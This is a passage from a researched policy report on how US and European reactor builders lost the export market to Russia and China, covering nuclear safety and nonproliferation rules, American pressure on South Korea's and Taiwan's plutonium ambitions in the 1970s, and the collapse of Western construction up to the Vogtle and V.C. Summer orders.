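# The Western retreat from reactor construction and the rise of Russian and Chinese nuclear exports

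## What a reactor sale includes and who sets the rules

A reactor export is the sale of a nuclear power plant by a company in one country to a government or electricity company in another. From the 1970s on, American and European companies built fewer and fewer reactors, and Russian state suppliers came to hold most of the export market, with China a distant second. Many Western officials and analysts think this retreat deprived their governments of both revenue and a say in how safely other countries run reactors and how well they keep civilian programmes separate from weapons. The same reasoning has since appeared in debates over artificial intelligence. Whether it holds for reactors depends a good deal on what a sale includes and on the rules that apply to buyer and seller regardless of the vendor's nationality.

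### The package and the contract

A vendor is a company that designs and sells reactors, such as Westinghouse in the United States, Framatome in France, the Russian state corporation Rosatom or China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC). It could sell only a design and some heavy components, which suits a country with an established nuclear industry. A newcomer country, one building its first nuclear power plant, usually lacks trained operators, experienced inspectors and a place to put used fuel, and it may also lack the money. Rosatom offers such buyers an "integrated solution" of construction, operation, maintenance and staff development, according to *Chinese, Russian Nuclear Exports Threaten US Leadership*, a blog post from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association. *US nuclear-power leadership and the Chinese and Russian challenge* (Ichord, 2018) describes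 a Chinese equivalent that combines design, construction, labour, technology and financing.

The financing is often the largest part of the offer. When Russia and Egypt signed their final agreement in December 2017, Ichord put the price of the 4,800-megawatt plant at $25 billion. Russia, which is building the plant, agreed to lend Egypt most of that, as Adam Stulberg and Jonathan Darsey note in a memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study Russia and its neighbours.

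A reactor also needs fuel. Most power reactors, including the Russian VVER family, use ordinary water as coolant and run on uranium containing about 5 per cent uranium-235, the fissile isotope. Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent, and enrichment raises that share. Manufacturers make fuel assemblies to fit a particular reactor family, so the original vendor is at first the obvious supplier and sometimes the only one. Used fuel contains plutonium, which a country can extract by reprocessing. Enrichment and reprocessing have civilian uses, but both can also yield material for weapons. A buyer that imports its fuel and sends the used fuel back to the supplier, an arrangement known as spent-fuel take-back, has little practical need for either. Brennan (2025), in *Regaining U.S. Nuclear Energy Dominance*, counts take-back among the main attractions of a Russian reactor.

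The reactors themselves have a fairly reassuring proliferation record. Mark Hibbs, a nonproliferation analyst, reports in Squassoni's *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (2021) that international inspectors have never concluded that a country diverted plutonium for a nuclear explosive from a safeguarded power reactor. Most of the worry about reactor exports concerns the enrichment and reprocessing plants that might follow.

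Most power reactors were designed to run for 30 to 40 years, but some now in operation may run for 60 or more, according to Hibbs. Construction and dismantling add more years, so Brennan's phrase "century-long relationships" is only a slight exaggeration. The buyer can still get the turbines, the training and much of the maintenance from other suppliers. Ichord mentions, for example, that General Electric won the tenders to supply turbine generators for Russian reactors in Hungary and Turkey.

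The contract determines how much of the project the vendor controls. Under a turnkey or EPC (engineering, procurement and construction) contract, the vendor designs and builds the whole plant and hands it over to the buyer, who then owns and runs it and repays any loan. Under a build-own-operate (BOO) arrangement, the vendor pays for, owns and runs the plant and sells the electricity. The host country gets power without borrowing for the plant, but it gains much less experience running one.

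Vendor control can look like a danger or a safeguard, depending on who the vendor is. The National Academies record a proposal that Washington should rely less on strict written conditions and more on inspector access, and should favour "design, build, operate" deals, in which the supplier runs what it sells. According to Brennan, many buyers say they want sovereignty over their own fuel cycle but then pursue Russian and Chinese offers that give the supplier control of it.

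### Safety: the host country decides

Legal power over a reactor's safety belongs to the country where the reactor stands. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in Vienna in 1994 and in force since 1996, rests on that principle. Its text, in the Centre for International Law's *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), places no duty on a country for selling a reactor abroad. Each party must prohibit operation without a licence and must have a regulator that can issue, suspend and revoke licences, carry out inspections, and remain effectively separate from bodies that promote nuclear power. The licence holder has prime responsibility for safety. After a turnkey sale, the licence holder is normally a domestic utility. Under BOO, it is a company that the foreign vendor controls, and the regulator overseeing it may have been set up after the project began.

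The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body based in Vienna, publishes safety standards that are far more detailed than the convention but do not automatically bind states. The parties to the convention committed themselves to fundamental principles, largely those in a 1993 IAEA publication (IAEA, 2024), and the preamble treats more detailed international guidelines as guidance. A government can write the standards into its own regulations, and many disputes about particular plants concern whether it has done so and whether its regulator has the staff to apply them.

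Governments enforce the convention through peer review. At least every three years, each government reports on how it has met its obligations, and the others read the report, ask questions and discuss the answers. They do not inspect individual plants, and they have to trust the information each government supplies. The debates are confidential. If two parties disagree about what the treaty means, Article 29 requires them to consult at a meeting but provides no further way to settle the dispute. Parties that answered a survey for *Nuclear Safety*, a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, nonetheless rated the duties to report and to maintain a strong, independent regulator among the treaty's most useful features. There was also some concern about how little the public can see. Having to explain a weak regulator to other regulators may put some pressure on a government, but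 the process gives exporters no special standing and critics no power to stop a plant.

### Nonproliferation: a floor, and what suppliers add to it

The seller's government has a much larger part in the rules meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. These rules are based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. The treaty recognises the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a device before 1967. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the IAEA to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Parties to the treaty, including Russia and China, may not export reactors or fuel to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards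 cover what they send.

Safeguards are "full-scope" when they cover all of a country's nuclear material, whatever its origin. Even then, according to *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin 2026), inspectors in practice have access only to what the government has declared. The Additional Protocol, which states join voluntarily, gives the IAEA wider access to information and sites so that it can look for undeclared activity. By September 2026, 146 of these protocols were in force. Argentina and Brazil, which have nuclear industries of their own and are partners of the United States, had not signed one.

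Exporters added more rules after 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that ran with American heavy water. Alarmed exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and agreed on common guidelines in 1977, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. The version in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016) was issued on behalf of 48 governments, including Russia's and China's. It uses "should" throughout, and the guidelines have legal force only where a government writes them into its own export controls. If suppliers suspect a buyer of a violation, the remedy is to consult one another.

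The guidelines list a few conditions that the seller's government requires before anyone may deliver a reactor to a non-nuclear-weapon state. The buyer should have full-scope safeguards in force, give formal assurances against any explosive use, physically protect the material and pass nothing on without equivalent assurances. The full-scope requirement does not apply to agreements made before April 1992 or, for governments that adhered to the guidelines later, to agreements made before they adhered.

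Enrichment and reprocessing exports face a stricter test, which suppliers International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines for the export of sensitive technologies* (2011)

 reports on had adopted by that year. The buyer should be in full compliance with the NPT, should have an Additional Protocol or an accepted regional substitute, and should have committed itself to IAEA safety standards. None of those criteria applies to the sale of a reactor alone. A vendor's government can therefore stay within the guidelines while it sells to a country that has no Additional Protocol, belongs to no safety convention and hopes to enrich uranium one day. Suppliers may add conditions as a matter of national policy, and the dispute over Western, Russian and Chinese exports is largely about what each of them adds.

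American law also requires a 123 agreement, named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act, before any major nuclear export to a country. Kerr and Nikitin list nine criteria for these agreements. Among them, safeguards on what the United States supplies must continue permanently. The partner needs American consent to enrich or reprocess the supplied material, or to reprocess fuel used in an American-supplied reactor. If the partner explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement, the United States may demand the return of everything it supplied. The United Arab Emirates promised in 2009 to give up enrichment and reprocessing altogether, but the law does not require this, and American officials have had trouble getting other countries to make the same promise. The law does not strictly require an Additional Protocol either, but since 2020 a president who wants a new agreement with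 a country that has no such protocol has had to justify the agreement to Congress and wait 90 days.

Russian law also requires a framework agreement between governments before a joint nuclear project can start. In a PONARS Eurasia memo, Stulberg and Darsey describe this requirement as rare among suppliers.

| Rule | Binding on | If someone breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| National nuclear law and licences | The plant's operator, foreign or domestic | The host country's regulator can suspend or revoke the licence |
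| IAEA safety standards | No state automatically; operators where national law adopts them | Depends on national law |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Member states, for plants under their own jurisdiction | Questions at review meetings; consultation |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty and safeguards agreements | Member states, as buyers and as sellers | The IAEA's board can refer the case to the UN Security Council |
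| Additional Protocol | States that have chosen to bring one into force | As for safeguards |
| NSG guidelines | No one in law; participating governments apply them through their own export controls | Suppliers consult and may suspend transfers |
| 123 agreement | The United States and the partner government | The United States can demand the return of supplies and must end exports, unless the president waives the cut-off |

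### The claim, and four routes of influence

Ichord, a former State Department official who had worked on nuclear safety in Eastern Europe, makes the standard argument that American nuclear business abroad brings "a culture that promotes safety, security of nuclear materials, and nonproliferation", and that the Russian and Chinese push challenges the framework the United States built after 1945. Dan Lipman, then a vice president of the Nuclear Energy Institute, made the same point when he asked for government help with exports, saying that American influence on norms was at stake as well as American jobs. The institute's members stood to gain from that help. Brennan, who does not sell reactors, argues that a country with a small market share has fewer tools to influence proliferation decisions and secure commitments.

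This view is plausible and widely held. Stulberg and Darsey describe a "near consensus among Western experts" that Russian dominance will spread lax standards. But Ichord offers his version as a postulate, and people who have looked for evidence are less sure. In an essay for Squassoni's collection, Corey Hinderstein examined five American nuclear relationships and concluded that peaceful cooperation has at best an incremental effect on whether a country pursues sensitive technology. Where pressure worked, the wider security relationship seemed to matter more than the nuclear trade.

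"Influence" covers several things, and a country could lose one while keeping another. This report uses its own division of influence into four routes to assess each of the cases that follow.

One way a supplier's government can set rules is through the conditions in the agreement. It names them before the sale, and the buyer accepts them or goes elsewhere. Hinderstein thinks that if the supplier ever has effective leverage, it is at this point, and that promises of later good behaviour are worth far less. These conditions are also the easiest basis for comparing rival suppliers. In their memo for PONARS Eurasia, Stulberg and Darsey scored the nonproliferation restrictions in 102 American and Russian framework agreements from 1990 to 2020. The American restrictions were consistently tight. The Russian ones varied widely, with nearly a quarter in the bottom third of the scale, but they had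 tightened markedly since 2010, when Rosatom was selling hardest. That counts against the idea that suppliers simply compete by loosening their conditions. However, the scores cover only the text of the agreements, not whether anyone enforces it.

A supplier can also withhold fuel, parts or money later. This works only if the buyer cannot get them elsewhere and the supplier is willing to accept its own losses. Canada suspended its nuclear aid within days of India's 1974 nuclear test, but India kept the technology it already had and tested five more devices in 1998. A supplier that has lent money for the plant also wants it to earn enough to repay the loan, and a supplier that owns the plant under a BOO contract would lose its own income by shutting it down.

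Sellers can also influence a buyer's rules through technical example, which is less visible than the other routes and the most relevant to safety. A regulator that has never licensed a reactor will naturally start from the safety case that the seller's own regulator accepted, and it may send its inspectors to train there. The buyer then picks up the seller's habits, good or bad, along with the design, even though no clause requires it. But a third country's regulator can offer training too, and Stulberg and Darsey consider the United States still the trusted leader in such services, though its vendors now build few reactors abroad.

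The remaining route is influence in international bodies, where governments write the guidelines and decide on exceptions. Membership does not depend on sales. Iceland and Malta have never had a nuclear power plant, yet both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Influence is harder to measure than membership, and a country with no nuclear industry may have less of it. In 2008, long after the boom years of American reactor exports, the United States was still able to persuade the group to exempt India from the full-scope safeguards rule. It used its influence to loosen a standard, partly in the hope of reactor orders. By 2021, according to Hinderstein's essay in Squassoni's collection, no American vendor had signed a significant contract in India.

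## South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s: American influence as the main supplier

The United States first exported nuclear technology partly to control it. In December 1953 President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, which shared civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised to use it only for peaceful purposes. South Korea signed an agreement in 1956. Choi and Lee (2024) report in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* that the agreement brought the country six kilograms of low-enriched uranium for a research reactor. In return, South Korea agreed not to enrich or reprocess American-supplied material without American consent.

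By the 1960s the United States was the dominant supplier of civilian nuclear technology, according to *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace*. For years the US government was also almost the only seller of uranium enrichment outside the Soviet bloc, so countries that bought American reactors depended on it for fuel too. When South Korea began building power reactors and needed far more uranium, the United States agreed in 1972 to supply it. Choi and Lee write that Washington believed Seoul would keep buying American reactors.

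### The French plant for Seoul

South Korea's president, General Park Chung-hee, wanted nuclear weapons as well as electricity, and he started a secret programme, Project 890, to develop them. The Nixon administration had decided in 1970 to withdraw a division, 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea, and Park doubted that the rest would stay. Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, reconstructs the American response to the programme from declassified cables.

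Park needed a reprocessing plant to obtain plutonium. South Korean officials approached American and Japanese companies in January 1972, but American opposition ended that attempt. In May they turned to France's atomic energy commission, the CEA. By April 1975 they had a contract with a French company, Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles (SGN), for a small plant, which they called a training laboratory. American officials calculated that in a year of uninterrupted operation it could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs.

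South Korea was also negotiating with Canada for a CANDU power reactor, which runs on natural uranium and so needs no American enrichment, and for a research reactor of the kind that had produced the plutonium for India's 1974 test. Even at the height of American dominance, the two purchases that worried Washington most were from other suppliers. The United States could not veto either purchase, so it needed the help of both sellers.

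Canada acted first. Embarrassed by India's test and anxious to avoid a repeat, it broke off the talks on the research reactor and made ratification of the NPT a condition of the CANDU sale. South Korea, which had put off ratification since 1968, ratified in the spring of 1975. A Canadian diplomat told the American embassy that Park had agreed largely because of the reactor. But ratification did not end the weapons programme. According to the Wilson Center, South Korean officials still thought they might get the research reactor, though the Canadians considered a sale unlikely.

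In June 1975 Washington claimed in a note to Seoul that their nuclear agreement gave the United States a veto over the reprocessing of any fuel used in American-built reactors. Seoul accepted this within weeks. Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council staff privately described the claim to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger as "our tortured interpretation" of the agreement. The claim was still useful because it reduced the supply of spent fuel that the French plant could lawfully process, but it did not stop South Korea from building the plant.

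Washington used financing and fuel as leverage. South Korea's first power reactor, Kori I, was waiting for its initial shipment of American fuel, which needed an export licence. Its second, Kori II, depended on a loan from the US Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports. Members of Congress had noticed the French deal. The State Department told its embassy that the legislators handling the loan had agreed to postpone hearings, and that the fuel licence had raised questions about American control over reprocessing. The administration could therefore present the threat to the loan and the fuel as coming from Congress and largely outside its control.

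Kissinger hesitated. In their first memorandum to him that July, Lodal and Elliott objected that the State Department had assumed it could keep the dispute separate from the defence relationship. They also doubted that success would last, because South Korea would still have its reasons for wanting a bomb and could "either approach another supplier or eventually build their own reprocessing plant." Kissinger approved the approach in August.

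South Korea twice refused to cancel the French plant that autumn. On 8 September the acting foreign minister, Lho Shing-yong, told Ambassador Richard Sneider that cancellation was impossible if South Korea was to keep its credibility with France. Sneider replied that South Korea was now jeopardising the Kori II loan and possibly future support for its whole nuclear power programme. The South Koreans asked repeatedly why the United States did not object to Japan buying a much larger French plant. Sneider answered that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the fortified border with North Korea. Meanwhile the IAEA's board approved safeguards for the South Korean plant, which made the sale legitimate under the rules of the day. One American official told a South Korean visitor that the United States objected to any plutonium plant in the country, however effective the safeguards.

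In a November memorandum to Kissinger, *Korean Reprocessing*, Habib and Lord (1975) set out three options: stronger opposition, a moratorium on construction, or acceptance of the plant with the risks reduced as far as possible. They suspected that Seoul was partly bluffing. Kissinger chose stronger opposition on 2 December. Eight days later, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Sneider warned the deputy prime minister of "very adverse implications". The State Department told Sneider that if Seoul still did not agree, he should raise the matter directly with Park and make clear that the South Koreans would be going ahead over "the profound objections" of the United States.

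The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023) reports that Seoul asked in December for "concrete information" on the American nuclear aid it would get in return for cancelling its contract for the French plant, and that Washington replied it would send people to discuss cooperation once Seoul had cancelled. Canada meanwhile refused to sell its reactor without an assurance that South Korea would not build the plant. In a State Department cable of 14 January 1976, *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing*, Sneider reported that the deputy prime minister thought his government had come a long way towards reversing its position and wanted more time. South Korea cancelled the contract that month. Kissinger and his Canadian counterpart agreed that they had delivered a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

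It is less clear how much of this was due to France. Choi and Lee think France's role was decisive. They argue that President Giscard d'Estaing wanted American missile technology and computers and was willing to give up the Korean sale for closer ties with Washington, but could not openly cancel a contract that the CEA and the Gaullists in his government supported. He therefore withheld approval and asked President Ford to get Seoul to cancel. In mid-December SGN told a South Korean official that the French president was holding up authorisation because he doubted Seoul's intentions. On their account, South Korea would not have received the plant even if it had kept the contract.

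The link between the missile technology and the French delay rests largely on timing. Burr's documents suggest that Washington may have needed to offer France less than that. Months earlier, a senior French official had told the Americans that there was not much money in reprocessing sales and that France would accept a cancellation if Saint-Gobain recovered its costs, which Lodal and Elliott put at about $4 million. Either way, American pressure on South Korea coincided with French reluctance to sell, and nobody can say how long Seoul would have held out if the French government had been determined to deliver.

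### Reactor loans or the alliance

Although the cables often discuss loans and fuel licences, the outcome is hard to credit to American nuclear trade alone, because the United States also had some 40,000 soldiers in South Korea.

Seoul cancelled the French contract in January 1976, but Park did not suspend Project 890 until December. There is good evidence that trade influenced the January decision. Sneider had identified the Kori II loan as what was at risk, and Canada had made its own reactor conditional. Lodal and Elliott had predicted in July 1975 that even South Koreans who favoured weapons could probably be persuaded to postpone reprocessing rather than lose "essential nuclear power reactors". South Korea needed the electricity soon, while reprocessing was a long-term option.

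In *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, Hayes and Moon (2011) draw on a declassified 1978 CIA report to find that Park suspended the programme in December 1976 after American officials told his senior officials directly that it threatened the alliance. American officers had also threatened early in 1976 to cut off support for nuclear power, but Hayes and Moon give most of the credit to reassurance. In August 1975 the US defence secretary visited Park, and the two agreed that their forces could stop a North Korean attack without nuclear weapons. In August 1976, after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers at the border, the United States responded with bombers and warships on a scale Park had not expected.

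The CIA also suggested that Park gave up the programme partly because it was going badly, and this explanation deserves some weight. The group of about fifty people working on the warhead suffered from "internal squabbling and technical incompetence" and had made little progress.

The events of 1977 and 1978 are probably the best evidence on the relative importance of trade and security. In January 1977 President Carter ordered the withdrawal of American nuclear weapons and the remaining infantry division. That September South Korea resumed its missile programme, and its researchers kept looking for permitted work that would keep a nuclear option open. Yet in June 1978 the CIA found no evidence that South Korea was designing a weapon or trying to acquire enrichment or reprocessing. Doubts about the alliance had revived the country's nuclear ambition, but the restrictions on plutonium held,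 so the supplier's pressure seems to have affected what South Korea could do much more than what it wanted. Corey Hinderstein concludes in Squassoni's collection that the wider security relationship matters more than nuclear trade. This is right about Park's motives but perhaps too dismissive of the loan and the licence.

### Taiwan

Taiwan's position was weaker. It had lost its seat at the United Nations in 1971, and the United States was moving towards recognising Beijing. Taiwan's nuclear research institute, which had close ties to the military, ran a Canadian-supplied research reactor of the same general type as India's and was building a small reprocessing laboratory. General Electric and Westinghouse supplied all six power reactors that Taiwan went on to complete, and the United States supplied their enriched fuel.

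In 1976 American officials became convinced that Taiwan was preparing to extract plutonium. The US ambassador protested, and in September Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised that Taiwan would not acquire reprocessing facilities or reprocess spent fuel. American experts who visited a few months later were not reassured. In 1977 the United States demanded that the institute shut down the research reactor, give up its reprocessing work, and open its activities to American scrutiny. Taiwan complied, and restarted the reactor the following year under closer monitoring.

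The United States explicitly threatened civil nuclear cooperation, which Taiwan could hardly ignore. Taiwan had little domestic energy and was building reactors as fast as it could, and few governments were willing to risk Beijing's displeasure by replacing the Americans. The defence treaty was still in force, so the United States was both nuclear supplier and protector, as it was in South Korea. But a threat to withdraw protection explains Taiwan's response less well than South Korea's, because Washington was already planning to end the treaty and was likely to do so whether or not Taiwan complied.

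The treaty lapsed in 1980. Some of the work resumed, and by 1987 Taiwan was secretly building another installation suited to separating plutonium. Washington learned of it from Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director and a CIA informant, who left for the United States in January 1988. Chiang, by then president, died the same month. American officials insisted to his successor, Lee Teng-hui, that Taiwan close the reactor permanently. Taiwan did so and gave up the reactor's heavy water. The United States was no longer bound by treaty to defend Taiwan, but it was still the main supplier of the island's weapons and reactors, and the record does not show how much each kind of dependence contributed to Taiwan's compliance.

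The 1988 episode shows that dependence on American reactors had not deterred Taiwan from trying again. American specialists visited Taiwan's laboratories, but the decisive information came from a spy, which is some evidence against the argument that selling reactors gives a government insight into the buyer's programme.

### Does supplying reactors restrain buyers or tempt them?

American pressure succeeded in South Korea and Taiwan, but two cases cannot settle whether nuclear assistance prevents the spread of weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries that received assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced a military threat. Fuhrmann argues that civilian assistance supplies trained people and materials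 with military uses, which makes a bomb look cheaper and more achievable to a government that later feels insecure.

Atoms for Peace helped create the South Korean nuclear expertise that Washington later spent a year and a half restraining. Burr's documents show South Korean nuclear scientists telling American diplomats that they had trained in the United States and spoke English, not French.

The statistical result is hard to interpret because a government that already wants a weapons option has good reason to sign civilian agreements, so the ambition may come before the assistance. Fuhrmann tried to allow for this, but nobody can observe secret intentions well enough to rule it out. Most countries that received help never started a weapons programme. The political scientist Nicholas Miller later compared countries with and without nuclear energy programmes, and did not find that those with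 programmes were significantly more likely to seek weapons. He suggested that a civilian programme makes secret weapons work easier to detect and gives a government more to lose from sanctions.

In *Supply to Deny*, Rebecca Davis Gibbons (2020) argues that the United States used nuclear assistance to bring recipients into nonproliferation commitments that they might otherwise have avoided. Canada's CANDU sale to South Korea is a clear example of the same bargain. Gibbons and Fuhrmann are partly measuring different things. A reactor sale can increase a country's ability to build weapons and also give the seller a way to stop it from doing so. Which effect is larger depends on whether the seller is prepared to use that leverage and whether the buyer can turn to another supplier.

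Miller's earlier article, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), argues that the threat of American sanctions worked mainly by deterring countries from starting weapons programmes. It draws on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a set of American sanctions episodes, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Countries that depended heavily on the United States could see what they would lose by seeking weapons, and mostly did not try. Miller argues that this is why sanctions rarely stopped programmes already under way after the late 1970s, by which time Congress had written them into law. They fell on isolated governments with less to lose. South Korea and Taiwan had started their programmes before the threat was credible, and yielded once it was.

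If Miller is right, the United States could lose its reactor exports and keep much of this influence, because he means economic and military dependence in general. Choi and Lee cite a related argument by Etel Solingen, that South Korea, Taiwan and Japan gave up on nuclear weapons because their economies relied on an American-led world market. Both arguments suggest that American influence is weakest over countries that trade little with the United States and do not expect its protection.

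Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, is more worried about lost control over exports. She divides the market into buyers, suppliers and "thwarters", great powers that try to limit what suppliers sell. Suppliers want market share, so when there are several, a buyer can play one off against another for better terms, including weaker restrictions on use. Even a buyer that negotiates with only one seller benefits, because the seller knows it has rivals. Only a cartel or a great power can prevent this, and great powers do so best when there is only one, or two that are not bitter rivals. Gheorghe counts seven countries that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two from 1975 to 1990, and one from 1991 to 2014, when another country gave up its weapons. Because several great powers now compete again, she expects controls to weaken.

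Gheorghe tests her theory on only ten countries, and her turning point in the mid-1970s also comes soon after the NPT. But the Korean documents show the mechanism she describes. In 1975, two officials, Lodal and Elliott, warned Kissinger that the new guidelines for exporters would be much looser than Washington's demands on Seoul. South Korea might then go to West Germany for a reprocessing plant that met the guidelines, and American companies might ask to sell on the same terms as everyone else.

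Her theory fits Canada less well. She holds that lesser powers lack the economic and military means to limit competition, yet Canada used the reactor it was selling to obtain an NPT ratification and, later, to help end the French deal. Canada chose to tighten its terms despite being a competitor, partly because the Indian test had shown its government that a careless sale could hurt it at home. This suggests that suppliers' own reasons to be strict matter as well as the number of suppliers.

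### The closed order book and the 1978 Act

The United States lost its dominance in enriched fuel before the decade ended. A common explanation is that Washington drove customers away, first by failing to supply them and then by imposing conditions they disliked.

In July 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants, stopped signing new long-term enrichment contracts because it had sold all the capacity it expected to have. It also made some existing foreign orders conditional. This alarmed utilities planning reactors that would run for decades. Brazil, one of the countries affected, signed an agreement with West Germany in June 1975 that covered up to eight reactors as well as enrichment and reprocessing technology.

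Brazil best supports the claim that the closure sent buyers elsewhere, but even there it was not the only reason. Brazil wanted its own fuel cycle, and the United States would not have sold it enrichment or reprocessing technology. In Europe, the search for alternatives had begun well before 1974. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together, in what became Urenco. France signed its first contract for Soviet enrichment in 1971 and founded the multinational enrichment company Eurodif in 1973. These governments did not want to depend on one foreign supplier, even a reliable one. The closure showed that their caution was sensible, and it must have helped the new companies find customers.

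The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which Carter signed in March 1978, required non-nuclear-weapon states to accept full-scope safeguards before they could receive major American nuclear exports. It also required the president to renegotiate existing agreements to include stricter terms. Countries with old contracts had two years before the safeguards requirement applied to them. Many saw this as the United States rewriting agreements it had already signed. The United States stopped fuel shipments to the European Community for several months in 1978 because the Community was slow to accept talks on its agreement.

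India was the hardest case. General Electric had built its Tarapur power station, and the United States had promised in 1963 to supply the fuel for thirty years. India refused full-scope safeguards. Carter sent more fuel in 1980 despite strong opposition in Congress, and in 1982 the two governments agreed that France would take over as supplier. The United States had lost a customer because of the Act, and India had still not accepted the safeguards. Canada similarly lost a sale to Argentina, which around 1980 bought a West German reactor although the Canadian offer was cheaper. West Germany, unlike Canada, had not insisted on full-scope safeguards.

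The United States lost sales because of its stricter conditions, mainly in countries that wanted to keep a weapons option open. Elsewhere the effect is much harder to see. Taiwan bought power reactors only from the United States. South Korea bought two from France in the early 1980s but continued to order mostly American designs, which became the basis of its own nuclear industry, which later entered the export market. Countries that had already accepted full-scope safeguards under the NPT had less reason to resent the new law, though the consent rights and the uncertainty irritated them.

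The timing also counts against the Act as the main cause of the American decline. *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace* traces that decline to the 1970s and blames it mostly on domestic opposition to nuclear power, which the executive branch could not overcome. American utilities had begun cancelling reactors several years before Carter signed the Act. French and West German vendors, whose governments set less strict conditions, also won few export orders in the 1980s, which suggests that strict conditions were not the main problem.

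In 1992, when American vendors were selling very little abroad, the Nuclear Suppliers Group made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply for all its members. France and West Germany had rejected that condition in the 1970s and had won business by not requiring it. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War did more to change their position than American reactor sales could have.

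## Westinghouse and Areva: how Western builders lost the export market

By 1992 American vendors had gone almost two decades without a domestic order that led to a finished plant. Utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974 and many earlier ones, more than a hundred in all. Domestic orders had paid for the factories and the training of engineers that vendors also needed for sales abroad, so the loss of the export market began largely with the lack of orders at home.

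### From cancelled orders to lost skills

Financial pressures caused much of the early decline. American demand for electricity had been doubling roughly every ten years, but growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil shock, and utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had ordered. Interest rates also rose, which especially hurt reactor owners, who borrow for years before selling any electricity. Opponents of nuclear power were also becoming better organised. In 1971 environmentalists won a court case that forced the Atomic Energy Commission to assess the environmental effects of the reactors it licensed. According to *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace*, the number of new plants planned in the United States fell from 125 in 1974 to 64 in 1977 and 2 in 1984.

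About half of those plans had therefore been dropped before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. After the accident, regulators tightened safety standards, builders had to alter half-finished plants, and costs rose again. Congress had already abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and its own Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the industry's two main advocates in Washington. The American share of reactor exports outside the communist world fell from 86 per cent in 1970–73 to 39 per cent in 1978–80. In 1980 congressional auditors could not determine the overall effect of the new export restrictions, but they thought the restrictions were a significant reason for losing contracts in Brazil and Iran.

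In Western Europe, the accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, had the larger effect. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the accident, and Italy had closed its reactors by 1990. West German utilities ordered no more reactors. France kept its programme but had nearly completed it. The state utility, EDF, had built most of its reactors in about fifteen years, had more capacity than it needed, and started no new ones between 1991 and 2007.

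Whatever the cause, a long gap in orders does similar harm to suppliers. A nuclear component has to arrive with records of where the steel came from, who welded it and who inspected it, and a factory that makes sound pipes but keeps poor records cannot supply a reactor. Companies keep people who can do this work only while orders keep coming. Hibbs (2017) recalls in *Does the U.S. Nuclear Industry Have a Future?* that half a dozen American vendors once set up about five reactors a year between them. Only General Electric and Westinghouse were left by 2017, and no American reactor started construction between 1977 and 2013. When Westinghouse resumed building at home, it had the reactor vessels made in South Korea.

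The two companies remained in the nuclear business and earned their money from fuel and engineering services, which they sold to about two-thirds of the roughly 450 reactors then operating worldwide. This work was less risky than building reactors, and it kept American companies in contact with foreign operators long after construction had stopped.

When reactors at Fukushima, in Japan, melted down in March 2011, Western vendors had already sold the plants that would ruin them. The accident does not explain why those projects were in trouble from the start, but it did eliminate many of the later orders that might have covered the losses on a bad first project. Germany decided to close its reactors by 2022, Siemens left the nuclear industry, and prospects worsened for Toshiba and Hitachi, the Japanese partners of Westinghouse and General Electric. Cheap natural gas discouraged American utilities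 from building reactors as much as Fukushima did.

### Vogtle and V.C. Summer

In 2005 President George W. Bush signed an energy law with financial incentives for new reactors, and within a few years American utilities had proposed more than two dozen. Westinghouse, which Toshiba bought in 2006, offered them the AP1000, a pressurised-water reactor of about 1,100 megawatts. Its safety systems use gravity and natural circulation to cool the core for three days without power or operators, which allowed Westinghouse to leave out many pumps, valves and pipes. The company planned to save more by having large sections of the plant, called modules, built in a factory and lifted into place on site.

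In 2008 two groups of utilities each ordered two reactors under engineering, procurement and construction contracts with Westinghouse and Shaw, an engineering company that owned a fifth of Westinghouse. Georgia Power and its partners ordered theirs for the Vogtle site, and South Carolina Electric & Gas and the state-owned Santee Cooper ordered theirs for the V.C. Summer site.

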